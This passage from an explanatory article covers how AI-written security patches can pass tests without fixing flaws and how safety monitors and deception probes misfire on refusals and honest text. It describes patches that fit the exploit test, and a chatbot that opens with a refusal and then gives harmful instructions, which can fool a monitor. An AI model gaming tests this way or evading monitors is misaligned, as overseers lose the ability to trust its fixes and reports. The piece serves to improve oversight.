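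The crudest fake fix removes whatever the attack was using. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a patch that deletes a critical function, which passes testing if no test depends on that function. Wei and colleagues describe a similar case in a login system that stored recent logins. An attacker could forge credentials that matched a stored login. A model's patch stopped the attack by leaving the password out of the stored entry, which disrupted normal logins. The patch passed the exploit test, and only the project's own tests revealed the problem.

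Some incomplete fixes are harder to spot. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) describes one in plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the target folder because the two dots mean "one folder up". In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path begins with the target folder's path. This stops `../escape.txt`, but if the target is `/tmp/x/target`, an attacker can still write to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, because that path begins with the same characters. More than nine years later, they changed the check to compare against the folder's path plus a slash.

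During those nine years, the fix would have passed a test that ran only the original exploit. A judge that compared new patches with the official one would have approved an exact copy of the incomplete check.

Iranmanesh and colleagues built a system that looks for such gaps. One AI agent writes an exploit for a known flaw and a second writes a patch. The first agent then attacks the patched program with a different exploit for the same flaw, and the second agent has to block that one too. Neither agent decides whether it has succeeded, because a separate program runs the exploits and records the results.

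In a test on 101 known flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacking agent found another working exploit in 41 percent of runs after the patch had blocked the first one. The share of incomplete first patches may be higher, because the agent could have missed exploits in the other runs.

The researchers scored the final patches with exploits that neither agent had seen. For comparison, they had the coding agent Claude Code write patches from the same information in a single pass.

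| Hidden exploits | Blocked after a single pass | Blocked after repeated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Official fix blocks them | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Still work after the official fix | 42.1% | 62.5% |

Attacking the patches made them better, but about 15 percent of the exploits that the official fix stops still worked against them. Official fixes are an imperfect standard, as the second row shows. Researchers confirmed gaps in these fixes, and developers later closed 14 of them, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix.

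Hiding the exploits matters because a repair system may otherwise fit its patch to the test. Iranmanesh and colleagues use the term "oracle-reuse problem" for cases where the same evidence is used to guide a repair and then to judge whether it succeeded. Some of Wei and colleagues' results may have this problem. Gemini 2.5's successes rose from 52 to 122 out of 230 when models could see why a patch had failed and try again, for up to five rounds. But the tests that provided this feedback were also used to judge success, so some of the extra patches may block little beyond the exploit in the test.

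A standard that looks strict can have the same gap. In the *VulnRepairEval* benchmark, Wang and colleagues count a patch as successful only if the original exploit no longer works. The 2016 patch to plexus-utils would have met this standard. The best of 12 models met it for 5 of 23 flaws.

An exploit can also fail because the program didn't build or the test timed out, and a careless check will record that as a successful fix. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore allow three outcomes: the exploit worked, the patch blocked it, or the test was inconclusive. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) also requires the exploit to work on the original program, stop working after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. If the exploit had stopped working because the test setup broke, removing the patch probably wouldn't make it work again.

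All 23 patches in that study passed this check, but the results come from the AI worker's own record of what happened when it ran the program. The researchers didn't rerun the exploits themselves, which makes the evidence weaker than the method could provide. The check also uses only one exploit per flaw, so it would miss a gap like the one in plexus-utils.

Checking whether a program contains a known patch is a different task. *Lares* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for compiled software, where the source code isn't available. Patches can be hard to detect because the changes may be small. One patch to the encryption library OpenSSL did little more than change how a line looks up a version number and replace a "greater than or equal" sign with an "equal" sign. A company can use such a tool to find products that still need an update, but like the change-history filter described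 earlier, it can't show whether the patch works.

### When a refusal resembles the harm

If a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent, its developers may train it to refuse, then run a monitor over its new answers to see whether the training worked. A refusal is a sign of this fix, but one such as "I can't explain how to make a nerve agent at home" contains the same alarming words as an answer that helps.

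Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. Saying that bananas have a peel uses the word "bananas", while saying that "bananas" has seven letters only mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) applied this distinction to replies opposing hate speech and misinformation. These replies often quote the claim they reject. In 1,826 pairs of a harmful statement and a reply, the longest run of text they shared averaged 3.4 words.

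Among the language models tested on detecting hate speech and misinformation, GPT-4 had the lowest average error rate in both tasks. It still flagged 8.9 percent of the replies to hate speech as hateful and 10.2 percent of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 11.1 and 22.1 percent, respectively. A smaller model trained to recognize fake news flagged 98 percent of the replies to misinformation, which made it useless for telling the two apart.

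In a separate task, the models classified each text as using or mentioning the harmful language. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the replies it misclassified in that task, compared with 4.5 percent of the others. This suggests that confusing mention with use causes some of the false alarms, though some texts may be harder to interpret in both tasks. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors.

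These models are old, so their exact rates are weak evidence of how current monitors perform. The study also compared the replies with harmful statements but not with ordinary harmless text, so some of the false alarms might have occurred even if the replies had quoted nothing.

A monitor can make the opposite mistake with refusals. A chatbot might begin with "I can't help with that" and then give harmful instructions anyway. If the monitor has learned that refusals are safe, it may approve the reply because of its first sentence, just as a vulnerability detector may approve a function because of a useless check.

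### Probes that flag honest text

Some monitors examine a model's internal activity as well as its words. A deception probe works like the probes described earlier for X-rays and code, but is meant to detect dishonesty in a language model. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing probes for Llama 3.3 70B on replies that contained falsehoods but weren't meant to fool anyone. In one test the model played a game that allowed only wrong answers, and in another it played an actor rehearsing a line about a grandmother's surgery.

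Both probes flagged 87 to 100 percent of the replies that were sarcastic, deliberately wrong or recited. They did better when the model paraphrased or translated somebody else's lie, flagging fewer than 36 percent of those replies. One possible reason is that the researchers averaged each probe's score over the whole reply, and the sample paraphrases and translations include harmless comments before or after the lie.

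The results also varied between the probes. When the model answered as a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96 percent of the replies and the other flagged 4 percent. The second probe was trained on unfinished statements, so the complete replies in this test were unlike its training data.

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined what eight such probes from earlier research respond to. They built three tests in which the truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the first, the false answer is the more likely one because earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers. In the second, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. In the third, only the wrong answer follows the formatting instructions. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to compare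 "(13)" with "[11]". Every probe failed at least one test.

The formatting test is the most relevant to safety training. A probe that fails it treats following instructions as a sign of honesty. A refusal doesn't do what the user asked, so such a probe might score refusals as suspicious. Training a model to refuse more often could then set off more alarms. This is only a possibility, because the test used formatting instructions, not refusals.

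The two studies also disagree on what counts as an error. Gupta and colleagues label the medieval peasant's false statements as honest because the model is openly playing a part, so they count an alarm as a mistake. Von Klinski and colleagues would count it as correct, since they label similar statements by a medieval physician as lies on the grounds that a user could still be misled. A developer has to decide whether such statements are lies before measuring a monitor's error rate.

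This evidence is all indirect, because none of these experiments compared a monitor's alarms on the same model before and after safety training. Jokes, rehearsed lines and replies to hate speech resemble refusals because they contain harmful or false words without endorsing them, but refusals have their own style, so a monitor may handle them better or worse. A direct study would send the same requests to both versions of a model, have people label the replies, and compare the monitor's error rates on the two.

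### Correcting the alarm count

A monitor can be misleading about how well a fix worked even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose a developer sends a chatbot 1,000 harmful requests. The chatbot obeys 500 of them before safety training and 50 afterwards. The monitor flags 90 percent of the replies in which the chatbot obeys and 20 percent of its refusals.

| | Harmful replies flagged | Refusals flagged | All flags | Flags that are false |
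|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 450 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 550 | 18% |
| After | 45 of 50 | 190 of 950 | 235 | 81% |

The number of harmful replies falls by 90 percent, but the number of flags falls by only 57 percent, because the monitor flags a fifth of the 450 new refusals that the fix created. A developer who went by the number of flags would greatly underestimate how well the training worked.

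If the developer knows the monitor's error rates, the true figure is easy to recover. Let *h* be the share of replies that are harmful and *f* the share that the monitor flags. The flags come from both kinds of reply:

```
f = 0.9·h + 0.2·(1 − h) = 0.2 + 0.7·h
h = (f − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2)
```

Before the training, *f* is 0.55 and the formula gives 0.35/0.7, or 50 percent. Afterwards, *f* is 0.235 and the formula gives 0.035/0.7, or 5 percent. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

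However, safety training can change both error rates. Refusals may become longer and describe the harm in more detail, which could set off more false alarms, or they may become short and bland. The harmful replies that training failed to prevent may also be harder for the monitor to recognize. The next table shows the results if a developer keeps using the old rates. In every row the chatbot still obeys 50 requests, so the correct answer is 5 percent.

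| After the training | Flags | Estimate from the old rates |
|---|---|---|
| Both error rates stay the same | 235 | 5% |
| The monitor flags 30% of refusals | 330 | 19% |
| The monitor flags 10% of refusals | 140 | −9% |
| The monitor catches 50% of harmful replies | 215 | 2% |

A developer can at least tell that a negative estimate is wrong. The other estimates look plausible, so the developer would have no reason to doubt them. The false alarm rate has an especially large effect after a successful fix, because nearly all the replies are then refusals.

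The developer therefore has to measure the error rates again on labelled replies from the fixed model, and a small sample isn't enough. If people read 400 refusals and the monitor flags 20 percent of them, the true rate could easily be 16 or 24 percent. That uncertainty alone could shift the estimate by about 5 percentage points in either direction, which is as large as the quantity the developer wants to measure.

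With only 235 flags, it may be easier to read them all and count the 45 harmful replies. The other five are among the 765 replies that the monitor didn't flag, and a random sample of 100 of those would probably contain one at most. To measure how often the monitor misses harmful replies, the developer needs a separate collection of them, ideally from the fixed model, since those from the old version may be easier to catch.

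The correction also works badly for a weak monitor. In the paired test described earlier, GPT-5.2 flagged 93 percent of vulnerable functions and 84 percent of patched ones. If a team repaired all of its 1,000 vulnerable functions, the number of flags would fall only from 930 to 840. The formula divides by the difference between the two rates, 0.09, so an error of one percentage point in the flag rate would move the estimate by about 11 points.

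### What a sound check needs

A check should begin by repeating the original failure. For a program, this means running the exploit on both the old and new versions in the same setup, to confirm that the exploit still works on the old one. For a chatbot, it means resending the requests the chatbot used to obey, several times each, because its answers vary. Crashes, timeouts and empty replies should count as inconclusive.

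The check also needs variants of the failure that the people or agents who made the fix haven't seen, such as other exploits for the same flaw, or harmful requests in different words or another language. It should include ordinary tasks too, because a chatbot that refuses everything would pass every test for harmful replies, and a patch that deletes the function under attack would stop the attack.

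Finally, the developer needs to measure the monitor's false alarm rate on fixed cases that people have confirmed are safe. For software, these could be patched functions that withstood a thorough search for new exploits. For a chatbot, they could be refusals and corrections that name the harm without helping anyone cause it. Adding known fake fixes lets the developer tell different kinds of failure apart, as these invented flag rates show.

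| Monitor | No fix | Fake fix | Working fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats signs of a fix as the hazard | 70% | 90% | 60% |
| Doesn't respond to fixes | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Accepts any fix | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Recognizes whether the fix works | 90% | 90% | 10% |

If a monitor treats signs of a fix as evidence of the hazard, it flags fake fixes more often than unfixed cases, because a fake fix adds those signs and leaves the hazard in place. A monitor that accepts any fix, even a fake one, gets the same results as a good monitor on unfixed cases and working fixes, so a developer can't tell the two monitors apart without testing them on fake fixes.
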